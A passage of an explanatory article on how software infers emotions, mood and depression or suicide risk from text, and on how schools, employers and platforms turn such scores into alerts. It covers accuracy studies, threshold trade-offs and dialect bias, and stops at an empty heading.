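# Emotion recognition from text and the monitoring of online users

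## How does software turn a message into an emotion label or an alert?

Text emotion recognition software assigns an emotion, such as anger or sadness, to a piece of writing or to its writer. It is closely related to sentiment analysis, a simpler task that companies have long applied to product reviews, which rates writing as positive, negative or neutral. Monitoring systems run this kind of software continuously on what identifiable people write. Some also send an alert to a person or an authority when a score or a keyword passes a set limit.

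Schools use such systems on pupils' documents, emails and chats, mainly to find signs of self-harm or violence. Employers use them on email and workplace chat to find threats and harassment, and sometimes to gauge morale. Social platforms and chatbot companies analyse the posts and conversations on their own services, both to find users in danger and to decide what to show or say next. Security agencies search posts for people who may turn violent. Anyone else who can obtain the text can do much the same. *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)* (Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das, 2026), a survey of 203 papers, lists platform operators, state actors and scrapers (who copy posts in bulk) as parties able to profile users.

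Suppose an office worker types "great, another Monday, I'm dead" into a team chat. Her felt emotion is what she experienced as she wrote, perhaps mild dread or nothing much. Her expressed emotion is what she meant to convey, most likely joking despair. The perceived emotion is what a reader thinks she feels. Readers will probably disagree about this, because "I'm dead" can mean exhaustion or helpless laughter, depending on who is talking to whom.

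Most software learns from readers' judgements, so it predicts perceived emotion. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a collection of nearly 100,000 labelled texts in 28 languages, defines its task as finding the emotion that most people would attribute to the speaker. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) instead tested whether language models agreed with writers' own accounts of their emotions, and no model got above 0.4 accuracy without worked examples in its instructions.

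### Counting words

The oldest method is a word list. A program splits the message into words, looks each one up in a list that links words to emotions ("furious" to anger, "weeping" to sadness) and counts the matches in each category. Lists for sentiment analysis give each word a number instead of a category. For VADER, a free sentiment tool for social media posts, ten people rated over 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), according to its *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*. The final list contains the roughly 7,500 entries whose average rating was not zero and whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Okay" scored 0.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

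In the Monday message, "great" contributes +3.1. If the list scored "dead" at −3 (an invented value), the two would almost cancel and the program would label the message neutral. If the list had no entry for "dead", the program would label the message cheerful. Both results are wrong because the program scores each word by its usual meaning and adds up the scores, but the joke depends on how the words combine.

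VADER has some rules for word order. "Extremely good" scores higher than "good" and "marginally good" scores lower, both by an average of 0.293, a figure the makers took from human ratings. Rules like this work for words that strengthen or weaken a neighbour. Sarcasm is much harder to write as a rule, because "great" followed by "Monday" isn't reliably a complaint.

Word lists remain in use because they need very little computing power and anyone can see why a message matched. Monitoring products still use keywords, often alongside the more complex methods below.

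### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually by giving each category a score. To train one, people label each of several thousand examples with the category it is supposed to belong to. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores come close to those labels, so nobody has to write the sorting rules.

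*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), the standard historical example, comes mostly from Google. It collected 58,009 English comments from the forum site Reddit, each 3 to 30 words and punctuation marks long, and sorted them into 27 emotions plus neutral. Twelve of the emotions are positive (admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief) and eleven are negative (anger, annoyance, disappointment, disapproval, disgust, embarrassment, fear, grief, nervousness, remorse, sadness). The other four (confusion, curiosity, realization, surprise) can be positive or negative.

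Three raters judged each comment, and two more joined if the three had no label in common. All were native English speakers from India. They saw only the comment, not its author or forum, and ticked every emotion they were reasonably confident the writer was expressing, or neutral if they were unsure. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. Before training, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen. If one rater had ticked amusement and annoyance for the Monday message, a second annoyance and a third sadness, only annoyance would have been kept as the correct answer.

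Other projects settle disagreement between raters differently. In BRIGHTER, raters give each emotion an intensity from 0 to 3, and the emotion counts as present if at least two raters give it 1 or more and the average exceeds 0.5. Suppose five raters score the Monday message for sadness as 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.4, so the message is not labeled sad. If one rater changes a 1 ("low") to a 2 ("moderate"), the average rises to 0.6 and the message is labeled sad.

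Demszky and colleagues used 80% of the comments to train their classifier, 10% to tune it and 10% for the final test. They built it by taking BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on general text, and adding a layer that returns 28 scores between 0 and 1. The scores are separate, so they need not add up to 1, and one message can get several labels. The Monday message might get 0.46 for annoyance, 0.41 for amusement, 0.25 for neutral and 0.18 for sadness (invented numbers). A message gets every label whose score reaches a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, the Monday message gets both annoyance and amusement, at 0.45 it gets only annoyance, and at 0.5 it gets no label.

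A score of 0.46 for annoyance reflects how strongly the message resembles examples that raters called annoyed, not how annoyed the writer is. Systems that estimate intensity need training data with intensity ratings. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) uses such data. It also scores its models separately on how well they recognise that an emotion is absent, on the grounds that false positives can cause problems in practice.

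How good was the GoEmotions classifier? Three measures recur throughout this field. Recall is the share of true cases that the system catches. Precision is the share of its positive answers (for a monitoring system, its alerts) that are correct. The F1 score combines them into one number from 0 to 1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a high F1 by labelling everything as sad.

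The classifier found 71% of the comments that raters had labelled sad (recall 0.71), but 62% of the comments it labelled sad did not have that label from the raters (precision 0.38). One rater may have chosen sadness for some of these, since single votes didn't count. Averaged over all categories, F1 was 0.46. It was 0.86 for gratitude, probably because grateful people tend to write "thanks", which is also why word lists do tolerably well on gratitude. F1 was 0.34 for annoyance and zero for grief.

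Grief was rare in the training data. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) counted 39 training comments labelled only as grief and 12,823 labelled only as neutral. F1 rose with broader categories, to 0.64 when Demszky and colleagues merged the emotions into six families plus neutral, and to 0.69 when they used only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. This is a problem for monitoring, because operators usually want to find the rare, specific states.

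### Asking a large language model

A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text, can classify a message from plain-language instructions, without anyone labelling example messages first. The operator writes a prompt containing a question, a list of permitted answers with a short description of each, and the message. The model returns a word, and an ordinary program checks that the word is on the list.

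Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, using 12,633 social media texts from ten datasets in five languages. The prompt, in Italian, was to choose the main emotion the message expressed from joy, sadness, anger and fear. They compared conventional classifiers with general language models and with "decision models", a kind of product that appeared in September and October 2026 and returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of a word. The measure was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four emotions.

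The three best prompted systems averaged about 0.71. A classifier trained and tested on the same dataset scored about 0.01 higher, though the data are consistent with a gap of 0.04 to 0.05. The prompted systems scored 0.08 to 0.15 higher than classifiers trained on a different dataset. The second comparison is probably more relevant to a school or an employer, which usually buys a product trained on other people's writing.

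Results on a single dataset can differ greatly from the averages. On GoEmotions, the trained classifiers scored about 0.77 and the three best prompted systems only 0.56 to 0.60. One of those systems, Jev, put 306 of 2,034 comments labelled joy under anger. Piccolo and colleagues suspect that the labels are partly responsible, since their version of the dataset counts all the positive emotions as joy, which a model using the everyday meaning of the word would not do.

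Piccolo and colleagues removed neutral texts, and every permitted answer was an emotion. Most workplace messages presumably express little emotion, so an employer can't use the test to estimate how often a monitoring system would find anger in a request for meeting notes. The model also has to label the Monday message as sadness, joy, anger or fear, because amusement and annoyance aren't options.

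Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Piccolo and colleagues put the price at about two US cents per thousand requests. At that price, a company whose 5,000 employees each send 40 short messages a day could classify every message for $4 a day. The larger saving may be in the labelling work, which an operator previously had to repeat for each new platform or language to get good results.

In principle, adding context would help most with our message. The GoEmotions raters saw one comment at a time, and the conventional classifiers in Piccolo's comparison took in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). A prompt to a large model can include the last fifty messages in the chat and a note that this team writes "I'm dead" when something is funny. We can't tell from Piccolo's results how much this improves the labels, because the comparison used only single posts. The added context also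 raises the price per message, and the system processes far more of what people wrote, including the messages of colleagues who happened to be in the same chat.

A chatbot can also ask questions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive assessment, which infers a psychological state from existing text such as diaries and posts, from active assessment, in which the model questions the person. Workplace monitoring is passive, but if the worker had typed her message to a chatbot, it could have asked whether she was tired or joking. Li and colleagues consider current models useful as auxiliary instruments under controlled conditions, but not as replacements for validated psychological tests or clinical judgement where the stakes are high.

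A single set of instructions can now work well for texts in several languages. When Piccolo and colleagues translated the Italian instructions into the language of each text, the scores of the three best systems changed by less than 0.01. But all five languages in that study are major European ones. Muhammad and colleagues tested the open models of 2024 and early 2025 and found that they did worse in languages with little digital text, and that for those languages they did better with English prompts. The best models available are now well ahead of those, so the gap may have narrowed. Piccolo's study can't show whether it has, because the only part of BRIGHTER it used was the German one.

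Prompted models also fail in ways that word lists do not. When Piccolo and colleagues sent the same requests twice to GPT-6 Luna, a general model from OpenAI, 4.6% of the answers changed. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-2B, picked the first option listed about one time in three, where an even spread would have been one in four. Its score also varied widely with the wording of the question.

Small models matter because an organisation can run them on its own machines, without sending messages to an outside company. Iyer and colleagues tested seven of them on GoEmotions. With all 28 labels in the prompt, the six larger models matched the dataset's label only 21 to 27% of the time. This rose to 46 to 50% when they chose between positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. When the prompt didn't list the labels, many answers fitted no category. Raters had labelled "Btw–I love your flair!" as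 love, but one model answered "Positive Emotional State".

### Emotion, mood, illness and intention

The methods described so far output an emotion label, but the people who set up alerts usually want something else. A school counsellor, for example, wants to know which pupil may be ill or may be about to hurt somebody, not simply which sentences are sad.

An emotion is a short reaction to something specific, such as irritation that it is Monday. A mood lasts longer, often for days, and need not be about anything. A mental illness is a condition that a clinician diagnoses against set criteria. For major depression, these include several symptoms that persist for at least two weeks and cause significant distress or impairment. An intention is a commitment to do something, such as resign, attack someone or end one's own life. People can hold an intention calmly and write about it in flat, practical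 sentences, or not write about it at all.

Predictions about emotion, mood, illness and intention each need different evidence to check them. For an emotion, a researcher can ask the writer at the time. Checking a mood requires repeated questions over days, an illness requires a clinical assessment, and an intention requires evidence of what the person later says or does. The GoEmotions labels include none of this evidence. If a sadness classifier scores very well on Reddit comments, it agrees with raters about those comments. An operator who uses it to find depressed employees is assuming that its labels are linked to depression, which the test didn't examine.

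### From a score to an alert

The remaining steps involve more data handling than language technology, but they determine who gets a visit from a counsellor or a call from human resources. Employers' systems are relatively well documented, and Microsoft's Communication Compliance is one example. Microsoft's *communication compliance solution overview* lists classifiers for threats, targeted harassment, discrimination and profanity. These are types of conduct, not emotions, but a score for threat passes through the same steps as a score for anger.

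The software first collects the text. Microsoft's *Create communication compliance policies* explains how an administrator chooses whether to inspect incoming, outgoing or internal messages, combines classifiers with keywords, and can exclude newsletters and other bulk mail to reduce false positives. Microsoft's software then scans messages hourly.

The software collects the content of the writing, meaning its words, punctuation and emoji. Typing rhythm is a different kind of data, made up of the timing of key presses, the pauses and the corrections. A program has to record it on the device or web page while the person types, because a stored message contains no trace of it. If the worker pastes in her complaint from last Monday, the software receives the same content but no record of how she typed it. The distinction matters legally because European law can treat typing rhythm as biometric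 data.

Next comes the limit. Suppose a system gives 100 people a distress score between 0 and 1, and that 10 of them really are in distress. That 10% is the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the people being watched. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly leaves alone. With invented numbers, three possible limits might work out like this:

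| Limit | Distressed people flagged (of 10) | Other people flagged (of 90) | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 27 | 90% | 70% | 25% | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 9 | 70% | 90% | 44% | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 99% | 75% | 0.43 |

The software is the same in all three rows. With a limit of 0.3, it misses one of the ten distressed people and flags 27 people who are fine. At 0.9, it flags only one person who is fine but misses seven of the distressed people. No limit eliminates both kinds of error, because the two groups' scores overlap. Precision would be lower in every row if fewer than one in ten people were distressed.

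The threshold with the highest F1, 0.6, is not necessarily the right choice, because F1 gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight and leaves out the people the system correctly did not flag. A school worried about suicide might accept 27 unnecessary conversations to miss one pupil rather than three. If an alert leads to discipline or a police visit, even the single false alarm at 0.9 may be too many.

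A limit also doesn't transfer well from one setting to another. If a classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, about 80% of the messages scored 0.8 would deserve the label. Piccolo and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It was about 0.09 to 0.10 for the decision models. For conventional classifiers, it was 0.13 on familiar data but 0.20 to 0.23 on datasets from elsewhere, where their confidence was far too high. A vendor that tunes a limit on one school's messages should therefore expect a different mix of errors at the next school.

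Many systems require more than one message before they send an alert. In Microsoft's product, the administrator sets how many messages must match within a given period. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Communications Compliance Takes New Look at Employee Interaction*, an undated article on an IT news site, describes a policy with a threshold of four violations within 60 minutes. A system meant to follow a person's mood would keep a running score for each account instead of counting matches. It might, for example, average the sadness scores from the past fourteen days and compare the result with a limit.

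Averaging reduces the effect of occasional mistakes but not repeated ones. A few sarcastic messages on one Monday would barely change a two-week score. But if the worker writes "I'm dead" several times a day because that is how her team talks, the software misreads it each time, and her average starts to make her look persistently unhappy.

Simple counts also produce more false alerts for people who write a lot. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the errors are independent, and one flag is enough for an alert. The chance of at least one false alert in a week is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for someone who writes n messages, which is about 10% for 10 messages and about 87% for 200. Requiring more flags or using a rate per message reduces the effect, but with a rate, one alarming message from somebody who rarely writes can dominate the result.

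After an alert, a person usually reviews the message, but the organisation decides what share of matches reviewers see. Microsoft's *Create and manage communication compliance policies* describes an older version of the settings in which the template for threats, discrimination and harassment sent all matches to reviewers, while the template for sensitive information sent only 10%. Lowering this share reduces the workload but doesn't make the classifier more precise, and it causes missed cases that aren't counted in the classifier's recall. Organisations can also use severity scores to manage the queue. Microsoft's *Purview compliance portal* (2024), a notice to customers, announced these scores for classifiers that detect hateful or violent content in over 100 languages.

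According to Microsoft's *Get started with communication compliance*, reviewers may be employees or outsiders, and the software replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default. This protects the writer from a curious colleague, but it may also hide who wrote a message and to whom, which is what a reviewer most needs to know to recognise a joke. A reviewer who has the surrounding chat will probably dismiss "great, another Monday, I'm dead" in a few seconds. The decision is harder for someone who sees only that sentence, labelled "self-harm", and has a few dozen similar items waiting. That reviewer is likely to pass it on if the penalty for missing a real case is severe.

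The last step is to pass the case on. At work it may go to a manager, human resources or the legal department; at a school, to a counsellor, the parents or the police. A platform may show the user a helpline number or contact the emergency services, and a security agency may open a file. The recipient may get the whole conversation and the score, or only a name, a category and a time. With only those details, the recipient cannot tell if the score barely passed the limit, for example 0.61 against a limit of 0.6.

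## Can text reveal what its writer feels?

A counsellor who gets an alert that a pupil seems sad wants to know whether the pupil is sad. Software trained on outside readers' emotion labels is usually tested on such labels too, so it can score well even where the readers misjudged what the writer felt.

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) describes a post written to commemorate a mother who had died, which its writer labelled as sad. One of the three readers guessed that there had been a death and chose sadness. The other two chose joy, and one of them saw only a son with his mother. If a test took the majority vote as the correct answer, a program that answered "sadness" would be marked wrong even though it was right about the writer.

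A model's score can depend heavily on whose ratings count as correct. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings just after speaking. Models that read only the transcripts scored 0.62 to 0.64 against observers' ratings of valence (how negative or positive a feeling is), but about 0.31 against the speakers' own ratings, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

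Part of that drop may come from the observers rating short segments while the speakers rated whole monologues. But the human observers did no better. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue, the averages agreed with the speakers' own ratings at 0.35 for valence and not at all for activation.

### Tests against the author's own label

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether others can identify the emotions that people express in social media posts. In the study, 123 users in the United States uploaded screenshots of 729 of their posts from the past year and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, using the 28 GoEmotions labels. Six strangers then labelled each post, three who shared the author's age group, gender and race and three who differed on at least two of these. Five language models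 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) received the same screenshots and much the same instructions. Li and colleagues compared the majority vote within each set of judges with the author's labels. The scores below are averages over the emotion categories.

| Judges | Precision (28 labels) | Recall (28 labels) | F1 (28 labels) | F1 (7 broad groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
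| Readers of similar background | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The models beat both groups of people only because they had higher recall. They chose more labels and so caught more of the author's emotions, but their labels were correct no more often than those of readers with a similar background. In monitoring, any emotion a model wrongly detects could cause a false alert, and these models almost never labelled a post neutral. The authors chose that label for 46 of the 729 posts, and the models chose it for about one.

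Some of these errors are near misses, such as joy for excitement. Merging the 28 labels into seven broad groups removes most of these near misses and raises the models' F1 to 0.54, so many of the remaining errors are confusions between quite different emotions. Agreement among models is also weak evidence of accuracy. The five models were unanimous about a given label for 84% of posts on average, compared with 70% for the human readers, but they were still often wrong about the author.

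Newer models have replaced all five, and more than half of the posts included images, so the figures are a rough guide to what current software can do with text alone. Li and colleagues also asked authors which emotions their posts expressed rather than which ones they had felt, so the F1 of 0.40 measures the easier task of recognizing expressed emotion.

Bagdon and colleagues collected 7,200 posts from 1,101 participants in the United Kingdom or Ireland. Each participant recalled an event that had made them feel a given emotion (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise) and that they had posted about with a picture. They described the event, then labelled both the emotion they had felt and the emotion the post expressed. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers tried to infer the author's answers.

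Individual readers scored an F1 of 0.47 against the emotions the writers expressed. Random guessing among six equally common emotions would score about 0.17, so the readers clearly detected something. But they scored 0.57 against one another, and a majority vote of three readers scored only 0.48 against the writers. Voting would have helped more if readers' mistakes were independent. The gap was most striking for joy, where readers scored 0.82 against one another and 0.58 against the writers.

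A classifier given only the text scored 0.50. It had an advantage over the readers because it had trained on the other 5,760 posts with the authors' own labels. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general model with no such training, scored 0.47 on the text, the same as an individual reader. Adding the picture raised the trained classifier's score by 0.01, and a random picture gave about the same score as the right one.

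In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the writer felt differed from the main emotion the post expressed. The share was 2% for posts expressing joy and 15% for those expressing disgust. On the mismatched posts, F1 fell by 0.25 for readers and 0.21 for the model. Writers tended to leave out negative emotions they had felt, and rarely added emotions they hadn't. The true rate of mismatch is probably higher than 10%, because the study includes only people who wrote about the event, not those who posted about something else or didn't post.

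### Knowing what happened

Bagdon and colleagues also asked readers to describe the event they thought had prompted each post, and used a program to score how similar each description was to the author's own. Readers' F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of judgements with the least similar descriptions, and rose through 0.44 and 0.51 to 0.61 in the quarter with the most similar. For sadness, it rose from 0.41 to 0.79.

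This could mean that writers who describe an event clearly also describe their feelings clearly. A second experiment makes it less likely that this is the full explanation. When Bagdon and colleagues trained the text classifier on the writers' event descriptions instead of their posts, with the target emotion words removed, its F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.60. The writers had left out of their posts information that would have helped the classifier.

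A better model can't fully make up for this. It may combine faint clues better than current software, and a monitoring system may have earlier messages to draw on. But when a pupil writes "well, that's that then" after a phone call from home, the school's files don't include the call. Even readers who understood the event well scored only 0.61, presumably because people react differently to the same event. A colleague's resignation might relieve one person and make another fear for their own job.

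Readers did best on sadness (0.60) and joy (0.58) and worst on disgust (0.38) and surprise (0.35). The text classifier did better than readers on surprise (0.48) and fear (0.53).

These scores don't carry over directly to a school or an office. The participants chose posts to fit a target emotion, so the posts probably involve stronger and more memorable feelings than everyday messages do. The participants also labelled the posts from memory. Every post came with a picture, and the targets included no neutral category. Each emotion was equally common in the study, but disgust is rare in ordinary workplace chat, so the precision of a "disgust" label would likely be much lower there.

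### A newer model, and the trouble with self-reports

Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues tested GPT-5 in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026). GPT-5 is newer than any model in Li's study, though OpenAI has since released stronger ones. The data came from service workers in the United States who repeatedly answered the question "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of feeling words. They also rated their own valence from 0 to 4 and their arousal (much the same as activation) from 0 to 2.

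GPT-5's estimates correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, a clear improvement on the contest organisers' simpler baseline system, which reached 0.557 and 0.299. If we treat 0.667 as an ordinary correlation, though, more than half of the variation in valence remains unexplained (1 − 0.667² ≈ 0.56). The conditions were also favourable, because the writers were answering a direct question about their feelings.

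One writer entered "Happy, Respected, Hopeful, Energy, Active" and rated their valence as 2, the midpoint. The model predicted 4, the maximum, without the writer's earlier entries and 2 with them. The writer's other entries in the example were also rated 2, so the model may simply have learned that this person chooses the midpoint. Hryhoryeva and colleagues list unvarying ratings among the data's quality problems. On average, the writer's history helped only slightly. In comparable runs with a smaller model, it raised the valence correlation from 0.629 to 0.647.

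Self-reports are therefore an imperfect standard for scoring judgments of emotion. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of the labels writers gave their own posts clearly didn't fit, but kept them because nobody can check from outside what a writer felt. Careless or inaccurate self-reports lower every judge's score, so the software may be somewhat better at identifying feelings than the figures suggest, though it is hard to say how much. These datasets contain no more direct measure of felt emotion, and employers and schools don't have one either.

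Predicting how a mood will change is a separate task, and text helped very little. Hryhoryeva and colleagues' best system for forecasting a writer's next change in valence and arousal used no text, only recent ratings and a few numbers representing each person's habits. It reached correlations of 0.675 and 0.683. A baseline that used only the previous rating reached 0.615 and 0.670, and one that also used the text did worse, at 0.430 and 0.405. The previous rating helps partly because a very high or low rating tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The test had only 46 cases, so small differences mean little. An operator hoping to predict a low mood normally has the text but not the ratings.

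### Where misreadings come from

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem of sarcasm with the sentence "I love morning classes", which can express joy or annoyance. Readers can't tell which from the words alone. The office worker's "great, another Monday, I'm dead" is easier to recognize as sarcasm because it exaggerates. Knowing the writer helps most here, but none of the human judges in Li's or Bagdon's studies were the writer's friends, teachers or colleagues.

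Missing context causes similar errors without any irony. Many of the posts that Li's judges read least accurately came from Reddit discussions, and the judges couldn't see the rest of the conversation. Other posts had few emotional words. In one, the author introduced a pet dove by name and species, with a smiley, and labelled the post as love, excitement and optimism. Punctuation can also suggest a feeling the writer doesn't have. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) gives the example of a father who answers a thoughtful text with "thanks." and seems cold because of the full stop, though that is how he types.

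People also write for an audience. Many writers in Li's study labelled a post of their own as neutral although it contained emotional language. Someone who is "thrilled to announce" a new role may be following convention, and a customer service agent who is "so sorry to hear that" is probably saying so because the job requires it. The software has to estimate how much of the wording is convention.

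Quoted words may not express the feelings of the person who sends them. If a calm employee pastes a customer's complaint, "I am furious and I want a refund", into a team chat, a word-list method will label the message as angry. A large language model will often recognise the quotation if the chat makes it clear, but an unmarked song lyric or a pupil's monologue for drama class is harder to recognise.

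Some errors are consistently in one direction. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) surveyed Twitter users about their outrage in real time and compared the answers with observers' judgements of their tweets. Observers tended to see more outrage than the users reported, especially observers who spent more time on social media to learn about politics. If raters like these label the training data, a classifier will probably learn to overestimate outrage as well.

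### Dialect, gender and language

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, examined tweets from Los Angeles in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. For 875 tweets, they compared software's emotion labels with human labels. Only African American readers fluent in the dialect labeled the tweets with many dialect features. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly labeled as angry 25% of the non-angry tweets with few or no dialect features and 60% of those with many.

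The 60% is partly due to a low cut-off, since Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present at a score of 0.05. But the disparity also appears with GPT-4o-mini, a small general model that OpenAI has since replaced. It made fewer false anger judgements than SpanEmo overall, but made them 2.8 times as often on the dialect-heavy tweets, where it also missed joy four times as often.

Profanity seems to be one reason. Labels from the software and from readers outside the community followed swear words more closely than labels from readers within it did. In this dialect, a swear word attached to an adjective may only add emphasis, and "you're a fool" can be friendly banter. Latimer, a version of the same GPT model with extra training on more varied sources, reduced the disparity for anger only from 2.8 to 2.6.

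This study also relies on labels from readers rather than authors. Only three readers belonged to the community, and about a quarter of the dialect-heavy tweets had a label from only one reader. But those three readers agreed closely about anger, and they are more likely than outsiders to know what the authors meant.

There is less evidence on gender. Li and colleagues matched readers to authors on age, gender and race together, and had too few posts to test each one separately. Matched readers scored only 0.04 higher in F1. Giving the models these three details about the author changed their scores very little.

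Research on languages other than English is growing. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in more than 30 languages, most of them with few digital resources. Comparisons with writers' own feelings remain much rarer. *Feeds Don't Tell the Whole Story* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and Kasaei, 2026) made one for Persian and found about 76% alignment between tweets and participants' real-life feelings, but only 28% for images. The 76% is encouraging, but it isn't comparable with an F1 score over 28 emotions, and it doesn't show how well the same method would work in another language or culture.

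### When text is a better guide

Text reveals feelings fairly well when people state them. The posts that Li's judges labelled almost perfectly used explicit language, such as "happy" for joy and "thank you" for gratitude. An alert triggered by "I feel completely hopeless" therefore deserves more weight than one based on short replies and missing exclamation marks, although the writer may be quoting someone or joking.

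How well text reveals feeling also depends on its subject. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate how personally significant each monologue was to its speaker, from 1 to 5. At level 5, agreement between the model's estimates of valence and the speakers' own ratings was 0.8. It was 0.49 at level 4 and close to zero at levels 1 and 2. The significance ratings may be wrong, since a model produced them and the researchers checked only a tenth by hand. The pattern is still plausible, since people talking about a divorce reveal more of their feelings than people talking about a hypothetical situation. It suggests that continuous monitoring of routine messages would work poorly, because most of them would presumably be at the lower levels.

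Broad distinctions are also more reliable than fine ones, as the GoEmotions scores showed. Iyer and colleagues grouped small models' internal representations of Reddit comments without using the emotion labels. The clearest split was between mostly positive and mostly negative comments. Fear and nervousness overlapped heavily, as did grief and sadness.

The models read emotion better than human strangers do, but how much better depends on the comparison. Bagdon's best classifier was significantly better than individual readers, but not significantly better than a majority vote of three. Software may well be more accurate for a company that would otherwise pay strangers to read posts. But these studies don't test whether a teacher should trust an alert over their own knowledge of a pupil.

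### Averages over many people

Individual errors matter less when the question is about a group. Suppose software estimates mood on a scale from 0 to 10, its typical error for one person is 2 points, and the errors are independent. The typical error of an average over n people is then 2/√n, or 0.1 points for 400 people. The estimates could therefore show that morale fell after layoffs, even if they were too unreliable to justify a conversation with any one employee.

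As with one person's two-week score, averaging doesn't remove a recurring error. If a department's slang makes each member look half a point sadder, its average will be half a point too low whether it has 40 members or 4,000. Comparing the department with another one doesn't help, but comparing it with its own past does, as long as its slang and membership stay about the same.

Dialect can produce large errors of this kind. If 10% of the messages in each of two groups are angry, and software catches 80% of those, SpanEmo's false positive rates of 25% and 60% would lead it to label about 31% of the first group's messages as angry and 62% of the second's. Collecting more messages would make both figures more precise but would not remove the error.

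Across 2.7 million tweets, Dorn and colleagues found that neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents had higher predicted anger (a correlation of 0.27) and slightly lower predicted joy (−0.10). These correlations could reflect a real difference in mood, but the error rates on the labelled tweets suggest that misread dialect accounts for at least some of the pattern. Human readers make a comparable mistake. In Brady's experiments, people who overestimated individuals' outrage then overestimated the outrage of the whole group.

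An organisation can look for such errors by surveying a random sample from each group and comparing the answers with the software's averages. If people answer an anonymous survey honestly, the organisation may no longer need the software to measure morale.

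## Can text reveal depression or suicide risk?

Software may correctly detect sadness in a text, but that sadness may come from the topic rather than from an illness. For *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) asked 457 university students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience. Negative words made up about 3.8% of the sad stories and 0.8% of the happy ones. In the sad stories, students with more depressive symptoms used slightly more negative words (a correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variation). In the happy stories, the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. A program that counted negative words would mostly have detected the assigned topic.

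Depression also involves much more than sadness. The standard criteria include loss of interest, poor sleep, changes in appetite, tiredness, trouble concentrating, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death. Most of these symptoms may not show up in an email about a deadline. A clinician can diagnose depression in someone who has lost interest in everything but does not feel especially sad. Someone whose partner has just left may write desperately sad messages for a few days without having a depressive disorder.

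Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, had a language model check Reddit posts for eight emotional states. Sadness, loneliness, anger, emptiness and "cognitive dysfunction" each add one point to a post's score, hopelessness and worthlessness each add two, and suicide intent adds three. A total of 7 or more counts as severe depression. Gulino and Petrucci modelled the cut-offs on clinical questionnaires, which record how often a person has had each symptom over the past two weeks, but their index scores a single post.

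Their best model agreed fairly well with human labels for the eight states (an average F1 of 0.70), but they had no clinical information about any of the writers. The model rated about 43% of posts in Reddit's depression forum as "severe". Posts in a forum for the partners of depressed people scored higher than posts in the anxiety forum, presumably because many of the partners' posts describe somebody else's depression.

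Predicting a suicide attempt from suicidal language is even harder. The writer may be describing thoughts from years ago, or current thoughts they will never act on. To test whether software can predict attempts, researchers have to collect text and then follow the writers for months or years. Testing whether it recognises suicidal language is far easier, because annotators can label the text quickly.

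*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) lists one study that falls somewhere between these two tests. Nobles and colleagues (2018) used text messages from 33 people and tried to separate days in suicidal periods from days when the person was depressed but had no suicidal thoughts and made no attempt. The software flagged 81% of the days in suicidal periods, but also 44% of the others. Since the researchers already knew which periods were which, these figures don't measure how often the software would have given a correct warning in advance.

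### Who counts as depressed

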